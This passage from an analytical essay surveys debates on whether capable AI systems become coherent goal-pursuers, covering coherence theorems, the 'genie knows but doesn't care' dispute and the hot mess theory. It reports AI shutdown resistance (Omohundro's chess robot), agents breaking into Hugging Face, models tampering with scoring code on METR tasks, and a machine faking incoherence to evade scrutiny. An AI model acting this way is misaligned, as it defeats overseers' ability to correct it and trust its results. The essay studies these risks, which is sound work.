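- The likely loss is large enough to be worth the trouble.
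- It treats the loss as a reason to change. (It might instead reason that each swap was good, so the whole series must have been good too.)
- It is able to alter its own preferences.

Present language models mostly fail the last condition, since they don't retrain themselves in ordinary use. But their developers retrain them when a fault becomes annoying enough, so the developers' standards matter more than the models' own. Developers won't try to remove an inconsistency that they don't notice or don't mind.

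Shah and Grace disagreed less than it seemed. In the discussion under Grace's post, they distinguished two steps: from being intelligent to having any goals at all, even weak and conflicting ones, and from having weak goals to having strong, consistent ones. Shah agreed that coherence arguments support the second step, by an unknown amount. He had meant to deny that mathematics supports the first. As an example, he said that a superintelligent expert system (a program that answers questions from stored knowledge) might not care about anything.

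Training could supply the missing step. In a more recent comment under Shah's essay, a defender of the argument objects that training by reward will penalise running in circles in almost any environment where the score depends on later results. A system trained that way won't end up with a very strong preference for one particular history of circular trades, even though such a preference is logically possible. As evidence, the commenter cites the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI traced to its own agents. Someone replying accepts nearly all of this but points out that the argument is about training and isn't part of the theorem. One first has to show that the machine cares about outcomes, and then coherence arguments can describe how it would pursue them well. The reply seems correct. It also strengthens the prediction in practice, because developers increasingly train models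 on whether they get results. Since writing his essay, Shah has come to think goal-directed machines are more likely, because he now thinks training by reward is more likely to lead to AGI. The break-in is weaker evidence than the commenter suggests. It shows that many actions can serve one plan, but the agents could still have inconsistent preferences about everything else.

Ngo had a different worry about Grace's argument, that nobody knows what it means for a real machine to have a utility function inside it. He compared utility to health points in a computer game. Characters die when their points reach zero, and one could prove theorems about why more points are better. Real people also die if they suffer enough damage, but that doesn't mean they have health points. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that if someone proved that doctors treating casualties should act as though patients had health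 points, it would be a great advance. Ngo agreed that it might help doctors decide whom to treat first, but doubted that it would help anyone build an artificial liver, because the concept has no clear meaning at the level of cells and tissues. Similarly, utility may be a good summary of how a competent agent makes trade-offs but a poor guide to how a machine works. Researchers have since tried to measure preferences in language models directly, but we can't be sure from their results what a more capable machine would be like.

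### Agents with gaps in their preferences

Critics have attacked completeness more than any other axiom. Someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a pianist may have no preference without being indifferent. An indifferent person would choose law if the salary went up by $100, but someone with a gap in their preferences might still be unable to decide.

In the 2023 post *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that the theorems do not establish that every agent either acts like an expected utility maximiser or throws away resources. An agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid doing either, although a gap can also leave it worse off. Suppose an agent prefers A to A-minus, a slightly worse version of A, and has no preference between B and either of them. If it starts with A, it may accept an offer to swap A for B, and then another to swap B for A-minus.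 It then has A-minus when it could have kept A.

Thornley's remedy is a rule never to choose an option worse than one already turned down. Once the agent has given up A for B, the rule forbids it to take A-minus, so it keeps B, which is no worse than A by its own standards. Nobody can lead it to a sure loss in this way, and its preferences remain as incomplete as before. The rule requires the agent to remember what it has turned down, which a competent machine should easily be able to do. Oddly, two agents with identical preferences may choose differently, because one that has given up A must refuse to swap B for A-minus, while one that started with B and never had the chance of A may accept.

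John Wentworth and David Lorell replied in "Why Not Subagents?" (2023) that an agent with gaps in its preferences would still gain by filling them. One can think of such an agent as a committee whose members want different things and can each veto a change. Suppose a delivery program prefers faster and cheaper routes but has no exchange rate between time and money, and keeps its current route whenever it has no preference. Tomorrow it will receive one of two equally likely offers, either a route that saves three hours but costs an extra pound or one that saves three pounds but takes an extra hour. The program would refuse either offer because each is worse than its current route in one respect.

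If it commits today to accepting whichever offer comes, it can expect to save

(½ × 3) − (½ × 1) = 1

hour on average, and also one pound on average. Both members of the committee prefer the commitment, so the program prefers it too, gaps and all. Having made the commitment, it acts as if an hour were worth somewhere between a third of a pound and three pounds. More offers of this kind would narrow the range further.

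This is a good reply, but it changes the argument. Thornley's agent avoids sure losses, and Wentworth and Lorell show that it can miss gains it could expect on average. To collect those gains, the agent has to foresee the offers and commit in advance, and it has no reason to fill a gap in its preferences that wouldn't make it miss such an offer. Their reply also assumes that the agent keeps what it has when it lacks a preference. If it chose at random instead, it would sometimes accept good offers without filling any gap, though it would still do worse on average than if it had committed.

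The dispute matters in practice because a gap in a machine's preferences could be useful. A machine with no preference between being switched off and left running would have no reason to use resources to prevent or bring about either. Omohundro's chess robot resists being switched off because it has a complete ranking that puts more chess above less. If competent agents tend to fill their gaps, designers who want to rely on a gap have to make sure it lasts.

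### Whether an AGI would avoid exploitation

The philosopher Adam Bales examines the whole argument in "Will AI avoid exploitation?". Harris's summary of the paper divides the argument into three claims, all of which Bales rejects: AI will avoid exploitation, avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and people can predict what an agent that maximises expected utility will do.

He disputes the claim that avoiding exploitation requires expected utility, because nobody has found an exploitation argument for continuity. Unlike Thornley, he accepts that such arguments exist for completeness, as well as for transitivity and independence. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, and finds C so terrible that it would always choose B for certain over a gamble between A and C, however small the chance of C. It will pay a penny to avoid a 10 per cent chance of C, and the same penny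 to avoid a chance of 0.1 per cent or one in a billion. This is peculiar, but it isn't a guaranteed loss, because each penny removes some risk of C.

A machine might well have such preferences. Its makers could, for example, instruct it to treat infinite suffering as infinitely bad. A swindler could then try to exploit it by promising an infinite benefit for £100. Bales doubts that the machine would pay, because it would also consider whether the swindler was lying and whether another use of the £100 had a better chance of producing infinite value.

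Some expect an AGI to avoid exploitation because its developers will work hard to make it competent, keeping the most capable versions and discarding the others. Being exploitable makes a system less competent, so this process should remove exploitability. This argument is strongest for losses that are frequent and large. If a machine has circular preferences among three things it never has to choose between, it will lose nothing, and neither it nor its developers will have much reason to look for the problem. A small patch may also be enough. One reader of Grace's post suggested that a creature facing a particular money pump might learn to avoid it and leave the rest of its preferences alone.

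Bales still sees uses for the theory. One could drop continuity and use a weaker formal model, which would make weaker predictions, or keep continuity as a simplifying assumption, as scientists do with many models. He thinks it is often more important to find out what goals a machine is likely to have than to get a formal model of its decisions right. That is sensible advice, because a prediction that a machine will maximise expected utility is of little use to someone who doesn't know whether the machine assigns high utility to curing diseases or to winning at chess.

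### A coherent mind or a coherent process

Even if training does exert pressure towards coherence, it is unclear what that pressure acts on. The LessWrong user 1a3orn, who doubts that capable AIs will end up with coherent single ends, starts from how people behave. People who want to get more done in the world earn money, take courses and make friends with the powerful, while those who want to sort out conflicting desires go on long walks, try new ways of living or take psychedelic mushrooms. These activities differ a good deal and sometimes compete for time. People who seek complete inner harmony can spend their whole lives on it and achieve nothing else.

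1a3orn also argued more generally that capability is mostly knowledge of the world, while coherence requires knowing and changing oneself. A mind with limited computing power has to divide its effort between them. 1a3orn added that both children and language models learn to act long before they can reflect on how they do it, and that by the time they can reflect, they have a tangle of habits that even they can't inspect.

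The best counterargument 1a3orn could think of was that people should expect coherent processes, not coherent minds. Training might leave a model's weights (the stored numbers that determine its behaviour) full of conflicting habits and still make any one run of the model on a task coherent. This was the main point of one reply, which argued that a long and complicated task requires many actions that all serve the same end, so anything that completes the task will look like an agent pursuing that end while it does so. On this view, AI companies are bound to produce this kind of coherence because they are trying to build systems that can do long tasks.

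1a3orn largely agreed, and thought it might be good news. Many people who worry about AI imagine that a model will have hidden goals of its own that stay the same in every run. If a model is coherent only within each run, the assistant could move billing records very consistently in the morning and help a competitor just as consistently in the afternoon, without pursuing any goal common to both.

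Others argued that coherence would spread from the process to the mind, because in a mind with conflicting parts, the parts that plan for the long term will outmanoeuvre those that don't. 1a3orn answered that training data and the environment usually shape a mind more than its own long-term plans do, and that other parts of the mind might combine against a part that planned too far ahead. Another participant said that people are extremely coherent when they play chess or multiply large numbers, and asked why a similar structure couldn't come to control everything a mind does. 1a3orn said that it could, but asked why anyone should expect this from training that didn't aim at it.

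The same participant then imagined two ferrets operating a person like a robot. The ferret that wants to argue online makes the robot drop a box of a hundred bagels so that it can argue for five minutes, and the ferret that wants bagels sells the robot's phone to buy three. Both would do better by cooperating, and the robot would then behave as though it had one set of preferences. The example resembles Wentworth and Lorell's committee and has a similar weakness, since the ferrets must be able to make a bargain and keep it. In a separate discussion of coherence, a critic argued that the parts of a learned mind have different amounts of influence in different situations. If so, no fixed set of weights would describe what they jointly want, and the ferret in control in one situation might ignore what the other had agreed to in another.

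Several participants thought 1a3orn's question no longer mattered much. One said that coherence doesn't have to emerge from training by accident, because developers are deliberately building systems that stay on task. Another held that a superintelligence that was a mess would be useless, and so not really a superintelligence. A third thought it plausible that AIs could remain a mess in some important respects all the way to superintelligence, a possibility that Sohl-Dickstein's hot mess theory takes further. The third participant agreed that a valuable system would need to keep a goal over a long period, even when someone was trying to trick it into emptying its bank account, but thought it could still fail at other things that people might call coherence, such as keeping a secret from a person with full control over it.

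By the end, the disagreement had narrowed to how long a single run will last. Models now usually start each task afresh. 1a3orn expected that to continue because developers have little need to join the runs together, but conceded that a model running for far longer than it did in training would be somewhat more worrying, because its behaviour might drift. An opponent thought companies would soon find ways for models to keep learning as they work. Such a model would carry its habits and aims from one task to the next, and the difference between a coherent process and a coherent mind would begin to disappear.

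## The view that a coherent machine would notice its goals are wrong

Omohundro expected a capable machine to repair its inconsistencies and then protect whatever goal it had. Richard Loosemore expects the same repairs but thinks they would extend to the goal. In his view, a machine coherent enough to be dangerous would notice if its makers had given it a goal they did not intend, and would change itself.

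### The nanny and the dopamine drip

*The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) argues that a well-known kind of story about machine intelligence contradicts itself. In one such story, programmers tell an extremely powerful machine to make people happy, and it decides that the easiest way is to put everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical linked to pleasure, whether they want it or not. Marcus used this example in a 2012 *New Yorker* article, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a similar one in which a machine rewires people's brains so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore objects that most people would doubt the sanity of anyone who proposed such a plan, yet the stories attribute it to a machine clever enough to overpower humanity.

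Loosemore argued that the stories depend on an unstated assumption, which he called the doctrine of logical infallibility. A machine that follows the doctrine can reach uncertain conclusions, but once it has reached one, it cannot consider that its reasoning might have gone wrong, however strong the evidence. He imagined the programmers explaining to the nanny that its reasoning can fail, for example through a design error that makes it act against their intentions, and that the drip is such an error. The story requires the nanny to reply that it doesn't care.

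A machine that intelligent would know it was fallible. It would know that many of its concepts have vague boundaries, that its probabilities contain errors, and that it often has to cut a search short, so that a conclusion can depend on exactly where it stopped. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version that appeared on LessWrong in 2015, Loosemore called the clash between this knowledge and the doctrine the heart of his argument. The whole argument runs roughly like this:

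1. The machine is so intelligent that people can't stop it.
2. Anything that intelligent knows that its reasoning and its design may contain mistakes.
3. It also knows what people mean by "happy", and it can hear them objecting to the drip. It therefore has overwhelming evidence that its plan comes from a mistake.
4. If it carries out the plan anyway, it must be treating its own conclusions as infallible.
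5. It then has a contradiction at the centre of its design, because it knows it is fallible and acts as if it were not.
6. A machine that tolerated this contradiction would reason badly about many other things, and would never have become so intelligent. A machine that did not tolerate it would change its design.
7. So no machine that people can't stop will carry out the plan.

In support of the sixth step, Loosemore argued that a machine that ignored one inconvenient truth had probably been ignoring others throughout its development, and so would not have developed very far. He also pointed out that a contradiction spreads through a logical system, as in the proof about the customer's debt. Microtheories like Cyc's can limit the spread, but Loosemore doubted that workarounds would help when the contradiction was in the part that controlled everything else.

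He ended optimistically, arguing that if anyone came close to building such a machine, they would ask it to help redesign itself long before it had access to any dopamine. The machine would then point out the contradiction and recommend removing it. It would not need to share human values to do this, because it would be trying to make itself more stable.

### Two ways to build a mind

Loosemore thought people believed these stories because they assumed every advanced AI would have the same kind of design, which he called "Canonical Logical AI". In this design, each basic element stands for something definite in the world, and rules of logic combine the elements into statements. A separate component holds the goals, also as statements, and breaks them into smaller goals. The system also maximises the expected value of a utility function. McCarthy's program for getting to the airport is an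 ancestor of this design, though the program had no utility function.

This was a fair description of what Loosemore's opponents had in mind. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) discussed a future AI whose utility function assigned values to states of affairs, and compared it to a genie that recognises only precise rules and so violates common sense. Loosemore took this literalness to be the doctrine he had described, under another name.

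His alternative was "swarm relaxation", in which many weak constraints connect a system's elements. Each element has some internal machinery and need not stand for anything by itself. The elements keep adjusting until they satisfy as many constraints as they can, and no single constraint has to be satisfied. The system's motives work the same way as its thinking, so no one sentence defines its goals.

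Suppose a logical machine and a swarm machine each have to make an elderly man happy. The logical machine has a statement that defines happiness as a high reading on some brain scan, and it searches for the action that raises the reading most. The swarm machine has thousands of weak associations between happiness and things like smiling, seeing friends, being free of pain and getting one's own way. Forcing the man onto a drip fits one or two of these associations very well but conflicts with nearly all the others, so the swarm machine would settle on another plan. Loosemore described such a machine as one whose reasoning consists entirely of sanity checks.

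He added that nobody had built a logical machine with anything like human intelligence, whereas there were about seven billion swarm relaxation systems, namely people. This is a good reason not to call the behaviour of logical machines inevitable. It is weaker evidence that swarm machines would be safe. People take account of a great deal of context, and some use it to cheat others very effectively, since a swindler has to understand what the victim wants.

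### Hibbard and the smiling faces

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had made a similar objection years before. In 2001 he proposed that fairly simple machines learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what these machines learned into more intelligent machines as their basic values. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine could satisfy these values by manufacturing vast numbers of tiny mannequins.

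In a mailing-list reply, Hibbard (2003) argued that this described a simple reflex and had nothing to do with intelligence. He said an intelligent mind would build a model of the world that connected happiness with family, food, friends, freedom and worthwhile work. He compared such a mind to a baby, who at first loves its mother for warmth, milk and smiles, and later values her in much richer ways. He added that he valued the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

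The dispute resumed in 2006, when Yudkowsky asked in a draft chapter whether a machine of this kind would fill the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard (2006) said in *Reply to AIRisk* that the example was contradictory, because in it a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy could not tell a tiny smiley face from a human face. In an email that June, Hibbard had written that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, they could also build a system that recognised human expressions more accurately than any person.

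Yudkowsky (2006) answered that "the AI *is* the code," so it would not read its code and decide whether it made sense. People call the smiley faces stupid because they judge the outcome by what they themselves want. While the machine is weak, it can't make microscopic faces, so nobody can teach it that such faces don't count. Once it can make them, it is too late, because a few frowning programmers count for little against a galaxy full of smiley faces. Hibbard replied that this was not a general problem and that Yudkowsky was relying on specific examples, such as primitive neural networks.

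In his 2008 essay *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky tried to show that the problem was general. He told a story, which he said might not be true, about researchers who trained a network to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. It did perfectly on photographs the researchers had kept back for testing, but no better than chance when the army tried it. The photographs with tanks had all been taken on cloudy days and the rest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

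A black-and-white image 256 pixels wide and 256 high has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible images. A concept of "smile" classifies each image as a smile or not, so the number of possible concepts is 2 to the power of 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶. An enormous number of these concepts fit any realistic set of training photographs, including some that count molecular smiley faces as smiles. Which one the machine learns depends on how it generalises, and nothing guarantees that it will generalise as its makers would. Yudkowsky added that even a perfect concept of a human smile might not help, because a powerful machine could fix someone's face in a permanent smile and make copies of it.

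Hibbard was right that a superintelligence could tell a smiley face from a person. But it might have two concepts: an accurate one in its knowledge of the world, and a cruder one, learned early, that determines its rewards. His 2001 proposal risked this by building a simpler machine's judgement into a cleverer one. By 2004 he had changed the plan so that the recogniser would keep learning and people would confirm what counted as happiness. This was an improvement, but Yudkowsky predicted that the machine would then mass-produce something resembling programmers who agree.

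### Knowing what people meant

The best-known reply to Loosemore is the slogan "the genie knows, but doesn't care", which Rob Bensinger of MIRI used in 2013 to answer an earlier article by Loosemore. Bensinger agreed that a superintelligence would understand what people meant by a wish, probably better than they did, but he argued that understanding a wish gives a machine no motive to grant it. The machine would act on the values its programmers had given it when they understood human values imperfectly. It could foresee that they would be horrified, and work out exactly what they should have written, and still have no reason to change.

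Programmers also could not solve the problem by telling the machine to become friendly once it was clever enough to know what "friendly" meant. They would have to write that instruction into an early version that did not yet understand it. If they got it slightly wrong, the later version would pursue the wrong thing with great skill. The superintelligence could tell them how to write the instruction properly, but they would have to write it before the superintelligence existed.

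MIRI's 2017 research agenda, quoted in Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), compares the machine to people who learn about evolution. People who learn that natural selection made sex pleasurable because it leads to reproduction do not conclude that contraception is abhorrent. They understand the process that gave them their desires, and see no inconsistency in acting against its apparent purpose.

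Loosemore complained that Bensinger had answered a different argument, that a machine too stupid to understand "be friendly" would be too stupid to do harm. Loosemore wanted to know why a machine would behave so bizarrely in this one case and nowhere else. If it couldn't see that making people happy involves giving them some say in the matter, why would it handle all the other subtleties well enough to outwit people trying to unplug it?

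Bensinger's essay supplies part of a good answer. A machine's mistake about facts tends to get in the way of what it is trying to do, which gives it a reason to correct the mistake. A mistake in its goal doesn't cause it to fail at that goal, so it could correct thousands of errors about electricity, human psychology and the habits of security guards and have no similar reason to correct its definition of happiness.

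### Whose mistake is it?

A commenter under the LessWrong version of Loosemore's essay made the disagreement more precise. Suppose the programmers want benevolence (B002), but the rule they write (B001) isn't quite the same. The machine will use its intelligence to maximise B001. It may realise that people would prefer B002, but the commenter asked why a machine built to maximise B001 would rewrite itself to maximise something else. Loosemore replied that this merely repeated the story his essay had shown to be incoherent.

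Another commenter accused Loosemore of equivocating over "benevolence". If the word refers to the rule in the machine's code, forcing people onto a drip may well count as benevolent. If it has its ordinary meaning, nothing in the story implies that the machine aims to be benevolent. Someone else asked whether a drive to seek the truth would make the machine care about real benevolence. Such a drive would presumably give the machine accurate beliefs about benevolence, but the machine could hold those beliefs without being benevolent. Critics also accused Loosemore of defining "superintelligence" to exclude anything capable of this mistake.

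Loosemore's defenders replied that a machine can miss the contradiction only if its goal system's definition of happiness is kept separate from what it has learned about happiness. They argued that designers choose that separation, and that a mind without it would find the conflict by itself. Their opponents answered that information about what people normally want has no effect unless the design connects it to the choice of actions.

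A programmer writes a chess program to play against her young son. She wants him to enjoy himself but forgets to make that part of the program's goal, so it beats him in twelve moves every time. Adding "she wants him to enjoy himself" to the program's knowledge would not change its moves, because it can believe this and still play to win without contradiction. If she had instead built it to give the boy an enjoyable game, and it had concluded that beating him quickly would achieve this, his tears would be evidence that it was failing at its own goal. Ignoring that evidence would be a mistake in reasoning.

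The third step of Loosemore's argument treats these two cases alike. He says the machine has evidence of a mistake, but people's objections may show only that the programmers made one. The machine can accept that it is fallible, check all its reasoning about the drip, and find that the drip does maximise what it was built to maximise. It can then go ahead without the doctrine of infallibility. But if its goal is to do what its makers meant, their objections count directly against the plan, and Loosemore's argument works well.

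Loosemore did recommend something like this. He wanted "checking code" that would compare the machine's plans with what the programmers said they intended, and he noted that Yudkowsky had called the idea extremely good. Yudkowsky had then worried that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might find it easier to rewire their brains. Loosemore asked why a machine that was supposed to check before acting would rewire anyone before checking. He argued that it would do so only if its makers had ranked efficiency above asking permission, and they could easily rank it lower.

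Loosemore's point about priorities is reasonable, since a rule to ask first could forbid many harmful plans without giving the machine a complete theory of human happiness. But the machine's makers would still have to specify correctly in its goals what counts as asking, and whether an answer counts if the machine has frightened or misled the person who gave it. The rule therefore makes the original problem smaller but doesn't remove it.

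### What language models have changed

When Loosemore and Bensinger were arguing, no machine could discuss what happiness meant. Language models can, and they resemble Loosemore's swarm systems more than his logical ones. They contain no list of goal statements, their individual elements rarely have a clear meaning, and many small influences determine each word. They don't resolve constraints in quite the way he described, but they are a better test of his ideas than anything he had in 2014.

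Barnett argued that these models should change some minds. He recalled an essay in which Yudkowsky imagined someone wishing for their mother to be far from the centre of a burning building, and a genie throwing her out of it. In another story, Mickey Mouse tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, had called this a "pretty realistic" depiction of AI. Unlike the genie and the broom, GPT-4 usually did what users meant, and when asked which outcomes were good, it answered about as sensibly as an ordinary person.

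Barnett thought GPT-4 had made one problem that MIRI described as difficult look easier. MIRI called it value identification, the problem of producing a function that can tell good outcomes from bad ones and that people can inspect and use. GPT-4 seemed close to providing one. This claim was narrower than many readers thought. Barnett accepted that MIRI had always expected a superintelligence to understand human values. He said MIRI had also described making a machine care about them as difficult, and he did not claim that GPT-4 cared about them.

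In a comment on Barnett's post, Yudkowsky replied that since 1996 he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He said the difficulty was getting the right thing into its preferences, and that the complexity of human wishes made this harder. Barnett answered that he had explicitly said the same about prediction. Another participant suggested a compromise reading, that programmers might once have needed to write a hugely complicated description of human values but could now write a short piece of code that asks GPT what is good. Barnett accepted this as reasonably accurate.

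A critic responded that a program could also phone a random number and ask whoever answered, which nobody thinks would solve the problem. Others found the comparison unfair because a stranger would be slower than the machine and know almost nothing about the decision, whereas a language model can be part of the machine and work from the same information. That is a real advantage, but the machine still has to act on the model's answer.

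Participants also disagreed about when machines would come to understand human concepts, and MIRI had clearly got some of this wrong. One commenter accused Yudkowsky of having expected it only around the time machines became superintelligent. Bensinger acknowledged that neither he nor Yudkowsky had expected such good language abilities so early, and that this had changed some of their models of AI. Yudkowsky saw the central role of language models as a small reason for hope, outweighed by how hard it is to see what goes on inside them. He also wanted machines to value things like having little impact on the world, and thought ordinary human writing would not teach them such values because people don't have them. Someone objected that people do at least write about them.

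One participant rejected the idea that models merely predict human preferences and never share them, and asked what evidence could show this. Another, who broadly agreed with MIRI, was willing to say that current models do care about people's preferences, but thought the important question was whether they would still care after becoming much more powerful or running for a long time. This second commenter would be more optimistic if users could no longer trick models into ignoring their rules.

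*The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence*, a post from October 2023, reports that the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell used an argument like Loosemore's in a public debate on AI risk. She was responding to the example of a machine that is told to fix climate change and gets rid of humanity. The post identifies this argument as a major reason why informed people disagree about the danger. A year after his own post, Barnett said that he had written it carelessly but hadn't changed his mind. He restated his claim in terms of behaviour, saying that models both understand instructions and usually carry them out as the user intended.

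Loosemore deserves some credit for saying that a system whose motives took in a lot of context would not seize on absurdly literal readings, since present models mostly don't. But they behave this way because their developers trained them on human writing and then rewarded the answers that people liked, not because the models found a contradiction in their design and repaired it.

Models can also know what a user wants and do something else. METR, which tests the abilities of AI models, reported in 2025 that several recent models had cheated on its programming tasks, for example by tampering with the code that scored their work. When asked, the models showed that they knew users would not want this, and they rejected such methods.

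This evidence counts against Loosemore's sixth step. The models that cheated were among the most capable of their time, and any conflict between their stated standards and their actions hadn't stopped them from becoming so capable. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues more generally that even the most capable systems will sometimes fail at seemingly obvious tasks, and that such failures don't by themselves show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence. A machine with a foolish goal therefore won't necessarily act foolishly when people try to stop it.

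It is less clear whether the cheating supports Bensinger. Training may have given a model a strong tendency to get high scores, which overrides a rule it understands. Or the model may fail to apply the rule while working on a task, as Cyc could miss a conclusion when the premises were in different contexts. Asking the model afterwards doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Reminding it of the rule just before it cheats would be more informative. If it then fixed the program honestly, that would suggest it had failed to connect two things it knew. If it cheated anyway, or began to hide what it was doing, it would look more like Bensinger's genie. Even a model that always responded to reminders would not be enough for Loosemore, whose machine has to notice the conflict unprompted.

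## The view that smarter systems are less coherent

Yudkowsky, Omohundro and Loosemore disagree about what a very capable machine would do, but all expect it to find and repair its own inconsistencies. Sohl-Dickstein suspects that systems instead tend to become less coherent as they become smarter. If he is right, building AGI is unlikely to produce a superintelligence that single-mindedly pursues one wrong goal.

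He thought that many arguments about AI risk rest on an unstated assumption that a superintelligent machine will also be "supercoherent", meaning far more coherent than any person or human institution. He doubted this partly because people, apparently the cleverest creatures on the planet, still change their aims and sabotage themselves all the time. He also doubted it because when language models did something unexpected, it was usually ill-conceived and almost never the pursuit of some other clear goal. A slightly different wording or random choice would have led to different behaviour.

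Sohl-Dickstein also argued more generally that requiring everything a system does to serve one goal is a very strong constraint, which should become harder to satisfy as systems get smarter, because smarter systems are usually more complex. Training a model to do well on a definite objective may not solve this, he argued, because people mostly use the finished model in situations unlike its training. For example, a language model first learns to predict text, but its users want help with their tax returns. Training by reward often has no fixed objective either, partly because the model learns from data that its earlier versions produced.

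### A survey of sixty entities

Nobody had an accepted way to measure coherence, so Sohl-Dickstein asked people for their judgement. He recruited 14 scientists he knew, all of whom had a PhD or were working towards one, and most of whom had done research in both neuroscience and machine learning. Four of them drew up lists of machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions, which came to 60 entities. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. (One person both wrote a list and ranked intelligence, which is probably why the later study gives the number of subjects as 15.)

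He told the people ranking intelligence to consider only how capable each entity was, not how well it used that capability. He gave the people ranking coherence the three questions about a single utility function, consistent goals and self-undermining behaviour, and presented them as different ways of asking the same thing. He shuffled the list for each person, asked nobody to rank both qualities and did not tell either group his hypothesis.

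The entities rated as smarter tended to be rated as less coherent. This was true among living creatures, organisations and machine-learning models. In his charts the relationship looks strong for creatures and models and weaker for organisations, though his text gives no correlation coefficients. The raters also rated the models as far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence.

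Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot experiment and acknowledged its weaknesses. The sample was small, and the participants had similar backgrounds. They largely agreed about which entities were intelligent but disagreed widely about which were coherent, so they may have understood the question about coherence differently. He also suggested that people may judge behavior incoherent when they don't understand the plan behind it. A crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone but do more things that people can't explain.

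### What the raters may have been judging

The three questions don't separate having one simple goal from not working against oneself, so the raters may partly have been ranking simplicity. One reader of the essay imagined an oak tree in a box with a lever that dispenses water. A thirsty rat might pull the lever, but a tree short of water would not. People could still rank the tree as more coherent than the rat, because a short description covers nearly everything an oak tree does. A thermostat has a similar advantage, since it appears to pursue a temperature when it is connected to a heater in an ordinary room, although anywhere else it just flips a switch.

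Another reader thought that smarter entities' failures look more like disorganisation and less like inability because smarter entities have more options. Someone who leaves a window open while the heating is on looks disorganised, because they could have closed it. A thermostat controlling the same heater wastes just as much energy but doesn't look disorganised, because it can't close windows.

The choice of organisations may have skewed the result. An organisation usually becomes well known because it is capable, coherent, or both, so a list of famous ones leaves out most of those that are neither. Among the organisations on the list, one that scores low on coherence probably became famous through its capability, and vice versa. The two qualities would then seem opposed on the list even if they were unrelated among organisations in general. The reader who pointed this out didn't think it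 could explain the rankings of animals and plants.

For these reasons, people might have produced the same rankings even if the hot mess theory were false. But the reasons don't show that it is false.

### Less coherent but more powerful

Other critics were willing to accept the rankings but denied that they were reassuring. One rewrote the essay from the point of view of amoebas worried about humans. The amoebas find that humans are much less coherent than amoebas and conclude that humans are unlikely to harm them. But people kill huge numbers of amoebas with soap and bleach, mostly without thinking about them. The US Congress, which ranked near the bottom for coherence, still passes laws that bind much more coherent entities.

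On this view, people who argue from incoherence have to show that it grows fast enough to outweigh the growth in power. Nobody has estimated either rate. They also risk counting incoherence twice, because any realistic measure of an agent's power already allows for the effort the agent wastes.

Sohl-Dickstein had anticipated part of this. He suggested that an entity's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction that it applies coherently. If the total rises from 10 to 100 while the fraction falls from 0.9 to 0.5, effective capability rises from 9 to 50, even though the entity has become much less coherent. He thought researchers could and should measure effective capability directly.

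One reader proposed replacing intelligence with this product throughout the usual arguments about AI risk, and thought the arguments would survive. A machine too incoherent to take over the world would also struggle to compete commercially with more coherent machines, and perhaps even to do well in training. This is the most damaging reply, because the theory could be true of intelligence in the abstract and still be false of the machines that companies choose to build.

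The theory would still affect what kinds of harm to expect. Sohl-Dickstein compared the likely harm from incoherent machines to industrial accidents and misinformation, and later said that losing control of a collection of such machines was worryingly plausible. He thought incoherence had one advantage, because it should be obvious throughout a machine's development, whereas a coherent machine with a slightly wrong goal might seem cooperative until the difference began to matter. He therefore suggested watching for systems in which intelligence and coherence start to rise together. A critic pointed out that a sufficiently clever and coherent machine could pretend to be incoherent.

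### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues set out to replace these opinions with measurements. They released their study in January 2026, and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, included it in its 2026 programme. They used an old distinction in statistics between two ways of missing a target. One archer's arrows all land close together to the left of the bullseye, while another's land all around it. The average position of the arrows is wrong for the archer who always shoots left (bias), while the other archer's arrows differ a great deal from each other (variance). With squared distances, the two parts add up:

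error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Error-incoherence ranges from 0, when a model fails in exactly the same way every time, to 1, when its answers are right on average and all of the error comes from scatter. Statisticians often separate consistent error from scatter when comparing models after repeated training. Hägele and colleagues instead asked a finished language model the same question repeatedly.

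An invented example shows how the measure works. Suppose a question has four possible answers, of which A is correct. One can write an answer as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, so that A is (1, 0, 0, 0) and B is (0, 1, 0, 0). An erratic model answers A in 90 per cent of its attempts and B in the other 10 per cent. A correct attempt has no error. A wrong one has a squared error of (1 − 0)² + (0 − 1)² = 2, so on average

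error = 0.1 × 2 = 0.2.

The model's average answer is (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0), which is not far from the correct one:

bias² = (1 − 0.9)² + (0 − 0.1)² = 0.02.

The remaining 0.18 is variance, so error-incoherence is 0.18 / 0.2 = 0.9. If the model does the same on every question, its error-incoherence on the whole test is also 0.9.

Now take a consistent model that always gets nine questions out of ten right and always gives the same wrong answer to the tenth. Like the previous model, it is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and its average error is 0.2, because its error is 2 on one question in ten. But its answers to a given question never vary, so its variance and error-incoherence are both 0.

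A model can also score as more incoherent because it has improved. If the erratic model in the example gives its wrong answer in a fraction p of its attempts, its error-incoherence is 1 − p. It would score 0.6 if it were wrong 40 per cent of the time and 0.99 if it were wrong 1 per cent.

For the multiple-choice tests, the study mainly used Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, instead of squared error. The most capable models gave a probability for each option instead of choosing one, and KL divergence is very large when a model gives the correct option a probability close to zero. The scores would therefore differ from those in the example, but error still splits into a consistent part and a variable part. Hägele and colleagues also tried squared error and found similar patterns.

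### The models and the tasks

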